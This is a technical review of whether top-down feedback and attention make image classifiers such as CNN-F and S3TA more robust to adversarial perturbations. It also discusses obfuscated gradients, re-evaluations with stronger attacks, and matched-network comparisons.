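The reconstruction loss is a more plausible alternative explanation. It trains the network to produce similar features for an adversarial image and its clean original. This could improve the forward filters even if the loop never ran during the tests, much as training with loops did in the network of Yan and colleagues. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for a feedforward network with comparable losses for this reason. Another test would be to train CNN-F as usual and switch off the feedback during testing, using an attack designed for a single forward pass.

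According to the slides, accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose over the iterations, while accuracy on clean images fell. The loop therefore has some effect at test time, though an attack aimed only at the first pass could again explain the rise.

The iterations also add computation. Huang and colleagues give no running times, but one can estimate the increase from the network's structure. Each iteration adds a downward and an upward pass through the looped layers, and the two passes take roughly the same amount of computation. With two iterations, classifying a CIFAR-10 image should take about four times the computation of the plain network, allowing for the early layers that run only once. Five iterations, as in the first Fashion-MNIST experiment, would take up to eleven times the computation of the plain network.

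### Beyond small images

Huang and colleagues tested adversarial robustness only on small images with ten classes. An earlier version of the paper also included an ImageNet experiment, in which adding feedback to VGG-16 lowered accuracy by 4.43%. The experiment compared the network's features with recordings from the V4 and IT areas of monkeys, and CNN-F appeared to match them better than VGG-16 did. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the initial evaluation was apparently flawed and the corrected results were qualitatively different. The published version omits the comparison. The conference accepted the paper mainly for the novelty of its approach.

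One reviewer asked whether someone could design an attack specifically for CNN-F. The end-to-end results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this is possible, but no later study seems to have tried. Such an attack could start from the perturbations that mislead the first pass and use SPSA to refine them against the final output, without gradients through AdaReLU. It could also try several smooth approximations and keep the most damaging result for each image.

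## S3TA, top-down attention trained on adversarial images

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019, presented at CVPR 2020) tested a network with top-down attention against attacks on ImageNet photographs rather than the small images used for CNN-F. The network, S3TA (soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention), processes an image's features several times and selects at each step which locations to draw information from. Zoran and colleagues, at DeepMind, adapted this mechanism from an Atari-playing program described in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019).

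### Keys, values and queries

S3TA starts by running the image once through a 152-layer ResNet. The ResNet's last feature maps form a grid of 28 by 28 locations, with 2,048 numbers at each. The first 32 numbers are the location's key, which is used for matching, and the other 2,016 are its value, which holds the information the rest of the network can use. S3TA also attaches 64 fixed numbers to both the key and the value to encode the location's position in the image.

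A recurrent controller then runs for a set number of time steps. At each step it produces a query $q$ from its previous state and its latest class scores. With $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value at location $i$, the attention weights $A_i$ and the answer $a$ are

$$A_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j)} \qquad\quad a = \sum_i A_i\, v_i$$

The weights add up to 1, so the answer is a weighted average of the values. The controller uses the answer to update its state, which determines the next queries. S3TA sends four queries at every step, each with its own attention map. The state after the last step gives the class probabilities.

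Suppose an image has only three locations, and each has a key of two numbers and a value of one number. The value measures how strongly the location resembles a dog.

| Location | Key | Value | Weight for query (1, 0) | Weight for query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Dog's legs in the grass | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trees | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

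For the query (1, 0), the products of query and key are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give the weights in the table and an answer of about 2.5. An ordinary ResNet weights all locations equally, which would give 1.7. If the controller's next query is (0, 1), most of the weight moves to the trees and the answer falls to about 0.8.

The controller starts from the same learned state for every image, so its first queries are always the same. Later queries vary with the image because they depend on the answers to earlier ones. S3TA applies each attention map equally to all 2,016 value features, so it selects locations, whereas dasNet selects filters.

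S3TA's feedback loop runs only between the controller and the last feature maps, and the attention does not change any feature maps. If a perturbation distorts the response to an edge in the first layer, that response stays distorted through all the steps. During training, gradients pass back through every step into the ResNet, so the early filters adapt to the attention, but at test time the ResNet is an ordinary feedforward network. S3TA therefore tests whether top-down selection of locations helps, whereas Predify and CNN-F try to repair early features through feedback.

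### Results on ImageNet

Zoran and colleagues used adversarial training with random targeted attacks. For each image, the attacker picks a wrong class at random and uses PGD to push the network towards it, with an ε of 16/255. They compared S3TA-16, the version with 16 time steps, with a plain ResNet-152 and with the network from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018). That network adds four blocks to a ResNet-152. For each location, a block averages the features across locations, giving more weight to similar ones, and adds the result to the original features. This is also a form of attention, but it needs only one forward pass.

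All three networks in the table trained on 30-step attacks. The figures are percentages of test images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 100-step attack | Accuracy, 1,000-step attack | Target class reached, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 63.62 | 39.56 | 36.18 | 41.37 |
| Feature denoising | 66.02 | 45.84 | 43.39 | 32.54 |
| S3TA-16 | 64.55 | 47.18 | 46.11 | 24.91 |

Under the 1,000-step attack, S3TA-16 was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the ResNet. The feature-denoising network, which has no loop, was 7.2 points more accurate than the ResNet. The ResNet baseline may also have been somewhat weak. Xie and colleagues measured 39.2% for their adversarially trained ResNet-152 at the same ε, even with 2,000 attack steps. Against that figure, S3TA-16's advantage would be about seven points.

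The advantage was smaller under untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label. After 200 steps at the same ε, S3TA-16 kept 9.8% accuracy, the feature-denoising network 7.5% and ResNet-152 6.3%. Zoran and colleagues prefer targeted attacks because an untargeted one may only make the network confuse two similar dog breeds. Untargeted errors may therefore be less serious, but 9.8% accuracy still offers little protection to anyone who needs the correct label. With a smaller ε of 4/255, S3TA-16 scored 46.75% and ResNet-152 39.7%. LLR, a network trained so that its loss changes more smoothly around each image, did about as well as S3TA, at 47.0%.

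### How much comes from looking again

S3TA differs from a ResNet mainly in that it reads the image through a bottleneck, a few weighted averages over locations, and does so repeatedly. To separate the effects of the bottleneck and the repetition, Zoran and colleagues trained versions that read the image 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, using 10-step attacks, which take less compute. They ran the 10,000-step test on only 2,200 images.

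| Network | Clean | 1,000-step attack | 10,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.66% | 29.50% | 27.64% |
| S3TA-2 | 72.30% | 33.97% | 32.63% |
| S3TA-4 | 72.48% | 37.99% | 35.43% |
| S3TA-8 | 72.14% | 38.48% | 35.44% |
| S3TA-16 | 72.54% | 38.70% | 36.96% |

Under the 1,000-step attack, two steps of attention added 4.5 percentage points, the next two added 4.0, and the last twelve added only 0.7. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which the network can counter a longer attack by running for more time steps. Their figures support this up to four steps, but further steps add little. The differences between the longer versions could also be due to chance, since the paper gives one result per network and no measure of variation between training runs.

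Each version was also trained separately for its own number of steps. S3TA-16 needed a schedule that took the label from the fourth step for the first 35 passes through the training data, from the eighth for the next 35, and from the sixteenth after that. The results therefore don't show that a user could make a trained S3TA more robust by running it for more steps.

Even S3TA-2 doesn't isolate the bottleneck, because its second set of queries already depends on the first answers. A version with fixed queries would have no top-down control. Mott and colleagues tested such a version on seven Atari games, and it did worse than the full model on six of them. Its median score was 274.7% of the human level, compared with 541.1% for the full model. On the seventh game, where enemies appear in a regular pattern, removing top-down control improved the score substantially. Top-down queries may matter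 less for classification, because a photograph stays the same, while choosing actions in a game depends on what happened earlier. Zoran and colleagues did not repeat this test on ImageNet.

### The larger feature map

The ResNet inside S3TA also differs from the baseline. A standard ResNet-152 produces 7×7 feature maps in its last layer. Zoran and colleagues removed some of the downsampling to get 28×28 maps, so that attention would have more locations to choose from. This leaves the number of weights unchanged but gives the last layers 16 times as many positions to compute. Going by the layer sizes, the whole ResNet needs about four times the computation.

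Larger maps might improve robustness without any attention. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained many variants of a 50-layer ResNet on adversarial images and tested them with 10-step PGD at an ε of 4/255. Removing an early pooling layer doubled the width and height of all later maps and raised accuracy from 30.43% to 32.86% without changing the number of weights. But a variant that shrank the maps slightly later, and still ended with maps of the usual size, reached 33.08%. The benefit may therefore come from keeping more detail in the early layers, which S3TA doesn't do, rather than from a larger final map.

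These experiments used a smaller network and weaker attacks, so they can't show how much of S3TA's gain comes from its larger maps. The S3TA paper doesn't include the direct test, a ResNet-152 with 28-by-28 maps and ordinary averaging, so the 4.5-point difference between ResNet-152 and S3TA-2 could come from the larger maps, the bottleneck, the controller or the single round of feedback. The 4.0-point difference between S3TA-2 and S3TA-4 is better evidence for repeated attention steps, since both models have the same maps and the same number of weights.

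### Checks for misleading gradients

An attack on S3TA has to follow gradients through up to 16 steps, so gradient obfuscation is a concern, as it was with CNN-F. Unlike CNN-F's modified operations, S3TA's attention is differentiable, and an attacker needs no approximations. Zoran and colleagues made several checks on the version of S3TA-16 trained with 30-step attacks:

- Starting a 1,000-step attack from 100 random points and keeping the most damaging result for each image lowered accuracy only from 46.74% to 45.78%.
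- With 10,000 steps, accuracy was still 46.20%.
- Plots for two S3TA networks trained with different numbers of time steps showed that the loss changed smoothly around an image, without the jagged surface that can trap an attack.
- SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Huang and colleagues also used, left accuracy at 59.6%, so it was weaker than PGD, as expected.

The SPSA test provides little evidence that S3TA's gradients are reliable, because the attack reached its target class on just 1.9% of the images. PGD reached it on 3.8% with only ten steps. A search as weak as SPSA's would probably miss most successful perturbations even if the gradients were misleading.

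Zoran and colleagues also tried Adam, a common optimisation method that adapts the step size for each pixel, whereas standard PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. This was much more effective than adding steps or restarts. With 250 steps, it lowered S3TA-16's accuracy to 36.83%, more than nine points below the result for 10,000 steps of standard PGD. So accuracy that has stopped falling as one attack gets longer can still fall under another. The order of the networks did not change. The feature-denoising network scored 32.99% and ResNet-152 26.38%, which made S3TA's advantage over the ResNet slightly larger than before.

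### Drawing attention to the background

Attention gives an attacker another way to cause an error. A perturbation can change the features of the object, or it can change a key so that the controller draws its information from somewhere else. In the dog example, suppose the attacker raises the product of the trees' key and the first query from 0 to 3. The weight of the trees then rises from 9% to 67%, and the answer falls from about 2.5 to 0.9, even though the dog's features have not changed. The next query depends on this answer, so the change can also affect later steps.

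Zoran and colleagues show an attack of this kind on S3TA-16 with "bloodhound" as the target class. Some of the four attention maps stayed on the main object, but others moved to a group of branches in the background. The perturbation had made the branches look slightly like a bloodhound, and the network gave the wrong label.

Perturbations against S3TA also sometimes contained large, recognisable shapes. An attack that made the model classify a wallet as a "beaver" added a beaver's head to the image, and another formed a camel's head from the bark of a tree. Perturbations against the ResNet consisted mostly of small, disconnected fragments. Zoran and colleagues suggest that attention combines information from large parts of the image, so the attacker's gradients also spread across it. They ask whether an image that has come to resemble the target class should still count as an adversarial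 example.

These are selected images, and Zoran and colleagues note that many successful perturbations have no visible structure. They don't report how often attention moves away from the object, or whether the move causes the error. One could test the causal question by replacing the attention maps for an attacked image with those for the clean original. If this restored the correct label, the move would be responsible; if not, the perturbation must also have changed the values enough to make the controller produce the wrong label.

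### Naturally difficult photographs

Zoran and colleagues also tested S3TA-16 on unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers, similar to those Luo and colleagues used. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced this collection, ImageNet-A, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and selected 7,500 clear ones from the rest. They estimate that people recognise about 90% of them.

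*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that S3TA-16 classified 7.83% of ImageNet-A images correctly. S3TA-16 did better than the adversarially trained ResNet-152 and the feature-denoising network, but worse than a ResNet with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which reweight feature maps in a single pass. The comparison is somewhat unfair to S3TA, which was trained on adversarial images, because that ResNet was trained on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A, from 2.17% to 1.68% for a ResNet-50. Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks to the same network, with ordinary training, raised accuracy from 2.17% to 6.17%.

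Selecting the right location should help with these photographs. Li and colleagues noticed that the objects are often small and the backgrounds cluttered or unusual. When they first located the object with a detector, ResNeXt-101 improved from 7.43% to 22.31%. S3TA's low score suggests that its attention often failed to find the object, though adversarial training may have hidden part of the benefit of attention.

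### Attention modules without a loop

If attention itself makes a network robust, attention modules that work in a single pass should also help against attacks. In *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021) added such modules to a ResNet-50 and used no adversarial training. Each module uses the current activity to calculate one factor for each feature map and one for each location. The table shows accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.05, or about 13/255.

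| Images | ResNet-50 | With attention modules |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.57% | 0.37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42.42% | 17.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.40% | 19.29% |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention helps when there are many classes, since CIFAR-100 has 100 and the other two datasets have ten each. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and the gain on CIFAR-100 may not be real robustness. It disappeared when the adversarial images came from another network, VGG-16: the version with attention scored 15.74% and the plain one 16.23%. The gain could therefore be due to poor gradients in the original attack. Without adversarial training, these modules gave no reliable protection.

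Results with adversarial training are mixed. Xie and colleagues found that their denoising blocks raised accuracy under 2,000-step PGD from 39.2% to 42.6%. Under shorter attacks, the denoising blocks did better than blocks that added the same number of weights but did no averaging, so the gain did not come just from size. In *RobArch*, squeeze-and-excitation blocks raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 30.43% to 32.64%, with about 8% more weights. But in *EasyRobust* (2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of block against a stronger combination of four attacks and found that it lowered accuracy from 34.9% to 33.56% in a ResNet-50 and from 41.04% to 37.18% in a ResNet-101. Accuracy on clean images rose in both networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports a loss of robustness on CIFAR-10.

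In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for the conflict. A squeeze-and-excitation block compresses its list of map averages by a factor $r$ before it calculates the multipliers. They found that robustness fell as $r$ increased, and that the blocks did harm when $r$ was above 32. They point out that the earlier CIFAR-10 study tested only an $r$ of 16. This can't be the whole explanation, since blocks with an $r$ of 16 weren't harmful in their own experiments.

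## Whether the adversarial gains survive stronger attacks

The adversarial gains of CNN-F and S3TA are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it. This is a particular problem for recurrent networks, because their loops interfere with the usual attacks in several ways.

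### Why a loop is hard to attack

PGD backpropagates the gradient from the network's output to the pixels, which in a looped network means going through every time step. Over ten steps, the gradient shrinks about a thousandfold if each step halves it, or grows by as much if each step doubles it. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so scaling the whole gradient equally would not affect the attack. But small values can round to zero, and a very large gradient is usually accurate only for a tiny change in the image, so a step of normal size may lead in the wrong direction.

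Some loops also contain operations with no useful gradient, such as the sign-dependent switches in CNN-F. Others add noise at each step or start from a random state, so a gradient calculated on one run partly fits that run's noise and may not work on the next.

The attacker also has to choose which time step to attack. Attacking only the first step favours the feedback network, as it did with CNN-F, while attacking the last step means propagating gradients back through the most steps.

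### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that such problems had often misled researchers. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

They distinguish three causes. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of non-differentiable operations, they can vary at random, or they can vanish or explode in a very long computation, such as a loop that feeds the output of one round into the next.

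One of the defences, PixelDefend, used a generative model to turn each image into a more probable one before classification. Its developers had ruled out an end-to-end attack because the gradients would vanish in the unrolled procedure. Athalye and colleagues ran the procedure as usual but calculated the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%.

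This technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the forward pass exact and uses a substitute only for the gradient. Using the substitute in both passes was far less effective, and against one defence it did not work at all. For defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT).

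They also list five signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A transfer or gradient-free attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change the pixels without limit. Accuracy should then be 0%, because the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack finds none.
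- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Feedforward networks can show these signs too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a 20-layer ResNet still classified 16% of images correctly under an iterative attack that could change every pixel by any amount. Any one of the five signs is a reason to try another attack, but the absence of all five doesn't prove that the gradients are good.

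### Nine defences that adapt to each image

The most relevant large re-evaluation is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022). It studied defences that run an optimisation for every image they classify, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network's weights or activity. Like feedback networks, these defences perform several rounds of computation on an image before labelling it.

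The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, except for the layer-by-layer correction, where ε = 2/255. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network without the defence. The first five defences start from a network that already used adversarial training or a similar method.

| What the defence does | Running time | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
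| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Moves the image away from all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Lowers the score of an attack detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores the structure of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Takes one step against an attack detector | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
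| Corrects activity layer by layer | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The defences made four of the five robust networks slightly less robust and did not improve the fifth. Among the remaining four networks, only the generative model made a large difference, and the 33.7% it reached is still well below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation at test time.

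The layer-by-layer correction is the defence most similar to the feedback networks. It adds a correction to the activity of each layer in a trained network. A simple model of each layer's normal activity reconstructs the activity it receives, and several steps of gradient descent find corrections that make the reconstruction errors small. Its developers had tested it with perturbations computed on the uncorrected network, and argued that an attack on the full defence was infeasible.

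Croce and colleagues had to train their own version, because no trained network was public and some settings were undocumented. This version had 34.5% accuracy under the original type of attack, compared with the claimed 50%. They then calculated the gradient as if the corrections did not depend on the image. Even with this approximate gradient, 20 steps of PGD cut accuracy to 9.5%. AutoPGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, cut it to 5.6%.

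Three other attacks could be useful against feedback networks. For the defence that makes altered copies agree, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, not just the last one. This pushed every round towards a wrong label and cut accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%. FGSM had often been stronger than PGD in the original tests, which was already a warning sign.

The full version of the defence that moves the image away from all classes runs for 20 rounds. Its accuracy was 61.1% against perturbations computed on a five-round version, compared with 65.9% against perturbations computed on the network without the defence. A shortened loop can therefore be a good substitute for the full one when computing an attack.

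The stable-state layer's measured accuracy was too high because of a flaw in how its developers transferred attacks. Their software returned the original image whenever it found no successful perturbation. The underlying network was already robust, so most attacks on it failed, and most of the "attacked" images in the transfer test were clean. When Croce and colleagues transferred the most damaging perturbation for each image, successful or not, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

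### How far the result applies to feedback networks

Croce and colleagues did not test dasNet, ORA, Predify, CNN-F or S3TA, or include them among the 14 further defences they list, so their result applies to feedback networks only by analogy.

The analogy is closest for Predify and CNN-F. Predify's error correction takes a gradient step on a reconstruction error at every time step, much like the layer-by-layer correction. An attacker could treat the feedback in either network as a constant, but nobody seems to have tried this. The analogy is weaker for S3TA, which optimises nothing at test time and consists of differentiable operations. Zoran and colleagues also attacked it end-to-end with many steps and restarts, so it has passed some of the tests that the nine defences failed.

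Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a loop can help simply by making attacks slower. Athalye and colleagues reject this, arguing that if an attack succeeds, it doesn't matter whether it took one second or ten. Croce and colleagues allow that extra computation by the defender might force the attacker to do even more. None of the nine defences demonstrated this advantage, and some took hundreds of times as long to classify an image.

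### More refinement steps in a motion network

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* directly tests whether more looping improves robustness. It mainly studies a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons connected as in a real fly. It includes for comparison RAFT, the network that refines its estimate of motion step by step.

The task was to decide whether an approaching object would hit the observer. The researchers kept RAFT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, using 1, 6 or 12 refinement steps. The attacker could change only the texture on the object's surface, and a 3D renderer then produced the video. Each PGD attack took 100 steps from two random starting points, with 15 attacks per condition. The robustness score is the average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, so a score of 1 would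 mean no errors at any size in that range.

| Refinement steps | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 |

The first five extra steps made little difference, but going from six steps to twelve clearly helped. Transfer and gradient-free attacks did not become less effective, though they should have if the extra steps had made the features themselves more robust.

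With six steps, RAFT scored lower under direct L∞ attacks (0.703) than under textures transferred from other networks (0.744), as expected. With twelve steps, the order reversed (0.793 direct, 0.741 transferred), which is one of the warning signs. The direct attack evidently missed more damaging textures, so poor gradients may explain much of the apparent gain from six to twelve steps.

A second white-box attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change, never fooled the twelve-step version on 80% of the video frames, although it did fool the versions with fewer steps. This failure could be another sign of poor gradients, but the attacker could change only the texture, and even unlimited changes to it might not have been enough.

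The gain also did not appear when the researchers retrained RAFT on coarser images like those a fly receives. Under L2 attacks, this version scored 0.531 with one step, 0.516 with six and 0.524 with twelve. They trained each design only once, so the results don't show how much robustness varies between training runs. RAFT's loop refines a motion estimate and does not send signals back to early image features, so the study is only indirect evidence about top-down feedback.

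### The records in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. This standard test combines two versions of APGD with another gradient-based attack and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's class scores. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the original AutoAttack study re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks and found that accuracy was lower than claimed for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

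Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard. In April 2026, the highest reliable accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 73.71% at an ε of 8/255, achieved by a very large feedforward network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The same network scored 93.68% on clean images. CNN-F's lowest accuracy at the same ε was 48.90%, against weaker attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2018 to 2024, so the record is not recent.

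Better training has raised the scores without a change of architecture. WideResNet-34-10, a widely used network, scored 44.04% with the standard adversarial training of 2018 and 56.17% with a 2020 method that used no extra images. This 12-point improvement is almost twice CNN-F's gain over its plain counterpart.

None of the leading entries on RobustBench is a feedback network. The closest uses the stable-state layer that Croce and colleagues tested, here added to a stronger network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but transferred perturbations reduced this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the network scored without the layer. RobustBench excludes random networks and those that optimise during classification. The second rule might exclude Predify, so the absence of feedback networks doesn't show that they would do badly.

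MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. It raised the best CIFAR-10 score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original network. On ImageNet, at an ε of 4/255, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack record in 2024 from 59.56% to 59.64%, a gain so small that it could easily disappear under BPDA too.

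*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Predify's gains under attack came from such networks, so the gains would need to survive a similar test.

### A looped network tested with AutoAttack

No test of a top-down feedback or predictive coding network with AutoAttack seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tests a network with lateral recurrence. Its units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is a vector of fixed length that rotates over three time steps per block in response to the image and to neighbouring vectors. The network first learned to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from another, then learned to classify, with no adversarial training.

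The model scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, which would be above the RobustBench record. The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. As expected, Square Attack alone was weaker than the full test, leaving accuracy at 81.81%.

But perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.59%, which is one of the warning signs. The true figure is therefore at most 70.59%, below the record, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower it further. One of the 2018 defences showed the same sign. Its reported accuracy with adversarial training was 80%, but only 67% under a transfer attack, and Athalye and colleagues eventually reduced it to 30%.

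More looping did not help this network. Increasing the time steps from three to five lowered clean accuracy from 86.81% to 65.36%, and the network scored 54.05% under attack. Giving the arrows four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows constrain one another more tightly, which prevents a perturbation from moving individual features freely. Alternatively, the two-dimensional version may mainly be harder to attack.

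### A protocol for testing a feedback network

The following steps combine the recommendations of Athalye and colleagues and Croce and colleagues with the particular problems of feedback loops:

1. Train a feedforward network in the same way, including any adversarial training and additional losses, and attack both networks equally hard. Also test the feedback network with its loop switched off.
2. Run APGD through the whole loop, with several loss functions and many random starts. Target the output that the user will receive, then each earlier time step, then all the steps together.
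3. If the gradients are missing or unreliable, keep the forward pass exact and try several substitutes for the gradient. These should include treating the feedback as a constant and computing the attack on a shorter loop.
4. If the network is random, average the gradient over many runs, and repeat the test with the randomness fixed.
5. Transfer perturbations from the feedforward network and from the feedback network's first pass. Use the most damaging perturbation for each image, even if it did not fool the network it came from.
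6. Add gradient-free attacks, including one that needs only the final label, and use them to refine the best perturbations from the earlier steps.
7. Increase ε until accuracy reaches zero, and check for the other warning signs.
8. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Report this figure for several training runs, along with the computation that each network needs per image.

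## Feedback tested against matched networks without it

A stronger attack can show whether a gain in robustness is real, but testing whether feedback produced it requires a comparison with a network that lacks feedback and is otherwise as similar as possible. Such networks are hard to match because a feedback loop also adds weights, computation and processing stages. Many earlier studies added lateral connections along with the top-down ones, and many trained only one copy of each network, although copies that start from different random weights can differ considerably.

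Greco and colleagues designed their 2025 study to avoid these problems. All their networks have lateral connections, and some also have top-down feedback. They matched the number of weights and trained ten copies of each type.

### Two networks of nearly equal size

The networks have three convolutional layers and classify CIFAR-10 images over ten time steps. In the version with feedback, the third layer sends its activity back to the first. The first layer computes

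$$b(t) = \tanh\big(W * x + U * h_1(t-1)\big)$$
$$z(t) = \text{Up}\big(h_3(t-1)\big)$$
$$h_1(t) = \tanh\big(V * [\,b(t),\, z(t)\,]\big)$$

The bottom-up stream $b$ combines the image with the first layer's previous activity. The top-down stream $z$ is the third layer's previous activity, which two learned layers (Up) enlarge to the right size. The filters $V$ then merge the two streams. The version without feedback has no $z$ or $V$, so $b$ is its first layer's output. Greco and colleagues call this version "feedforward", although it has lateral recurrence.

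| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature maps in the three layers | 64, 128, 256 | 80, 160, 288 |
| Learnable weights | 1,590,602 | 1,570,522 |
| Weights in the top-down path | 442,624 | 0 |

The top-down path uses about 28% of the weights, and the version without feedback has wider layers to compensate. But the feedback network's merging filters add a processing stage to every time step, and going by the layer sizes, it needs about 19% more computation per step. Kang and colleagues found that the number of successive stages predicted accuracy better than the number of weights, so the extra stage could account for part of any gain. A closer control would keep the merging filters but give them the first layer's own previous activity instead of the third layer's.

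### Results with and without dropout

Greco and colleagues trained half of the networks with dropout, giving each unit a 50% chance of being set to zero at each time step. The lateral and top-down connections passed on the remaining activity. Dropout is usually used to reduce overfitting, because it keeps units from depending on particular other units. Here it also simulated the variability of real neurons.

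They tested all the networks on clean images, on images with Gaussian noise in 5% to 95% of the pixels, and on FGSM images with an ε of 0.01 to 0.05. This table shows which version was more accurate:

| Test | Trained without dropout | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | No feedback, slightly | No feedback, slightly |
| Increasing Gaussian noise | No feedback | Feedback |
| Strong FGSM perturbations | Feedback | Feedback |

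Networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate under heavy noise and strong attack, and they also kept their accuracy better over the ten steps. On clean images, all four types reached about 70% accuracy, though feedback networks did slightly worse.

Greco and colleagues report "no evidence that feedback by itself confers such robustness". Their results under noise support this conclusion, but their results under adversarial attack do not, because feedback improved accuracy at high ε even without dropout. The differences were small, however. At an ε of 0.05, the plotted accuracies of all four network types were roughly between 34% and 40%.

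Dropout may matter under noise because it trains the network on a similar problem. It silences a new random set of units at each training step, so the network has to combine information from several steps to recover what is missing. The noise test likewise damages new random pixels at each step. The third layer's previous activity usefully summarizes the earlier steps, but a network trained without any disturbance has little need to use it to recover missing information.

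Greco and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found so little benefit from top-down feedback because they didn't use dropout. But dropout can't be a general requirement, because top-down connections helped with very noisy digits in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, which Greco and colleagues say used no dropout.

### Faster answers, mostly before the feedback arrives

The networks output class probabilities at every step, so they can also stop early. Greco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the network spreads them over many classes. Each network stopped once its entropy fell below a threshold chosen to balance speed and accuracy. The version with feedback and dropout was about twice as fast as the version with neither, but lost about 10% in accuracy.

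This speed probably doesn't come from feedback at test time. The average stopping times ranged only from about 1.1 to 2.3 steps, so the fastest networks must usually have stopped at the first step, before any feedback could arrive. Training with feedback may have changed the forward filters, as it did in Yan and colleagues' network, or the extra merging stage may have helped. A higher entropy threshold lets a network answer when its output is less certain, although Greco and colleagues describe the feedback network's high threshold as "cautious".

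### Intrinsic dimensionality

Greco and colleagues propose that feedback produces this robustness by confining the first layer's activity to fewer dimensions. The activity consists of tens of thousands of numbers, but these do not vary independently. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimensionality of two, because two numbers are enough to specify any point on it.

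They estimated this quantity with a method called TwoNN, which treats the activity for each image as a point and finds its two nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, then for evenly scattered points in $d$ dimensions

$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for points on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.04 in 20 dimensions. TwoNN estimates $d$ by finding the value that best fits the observed ratios.

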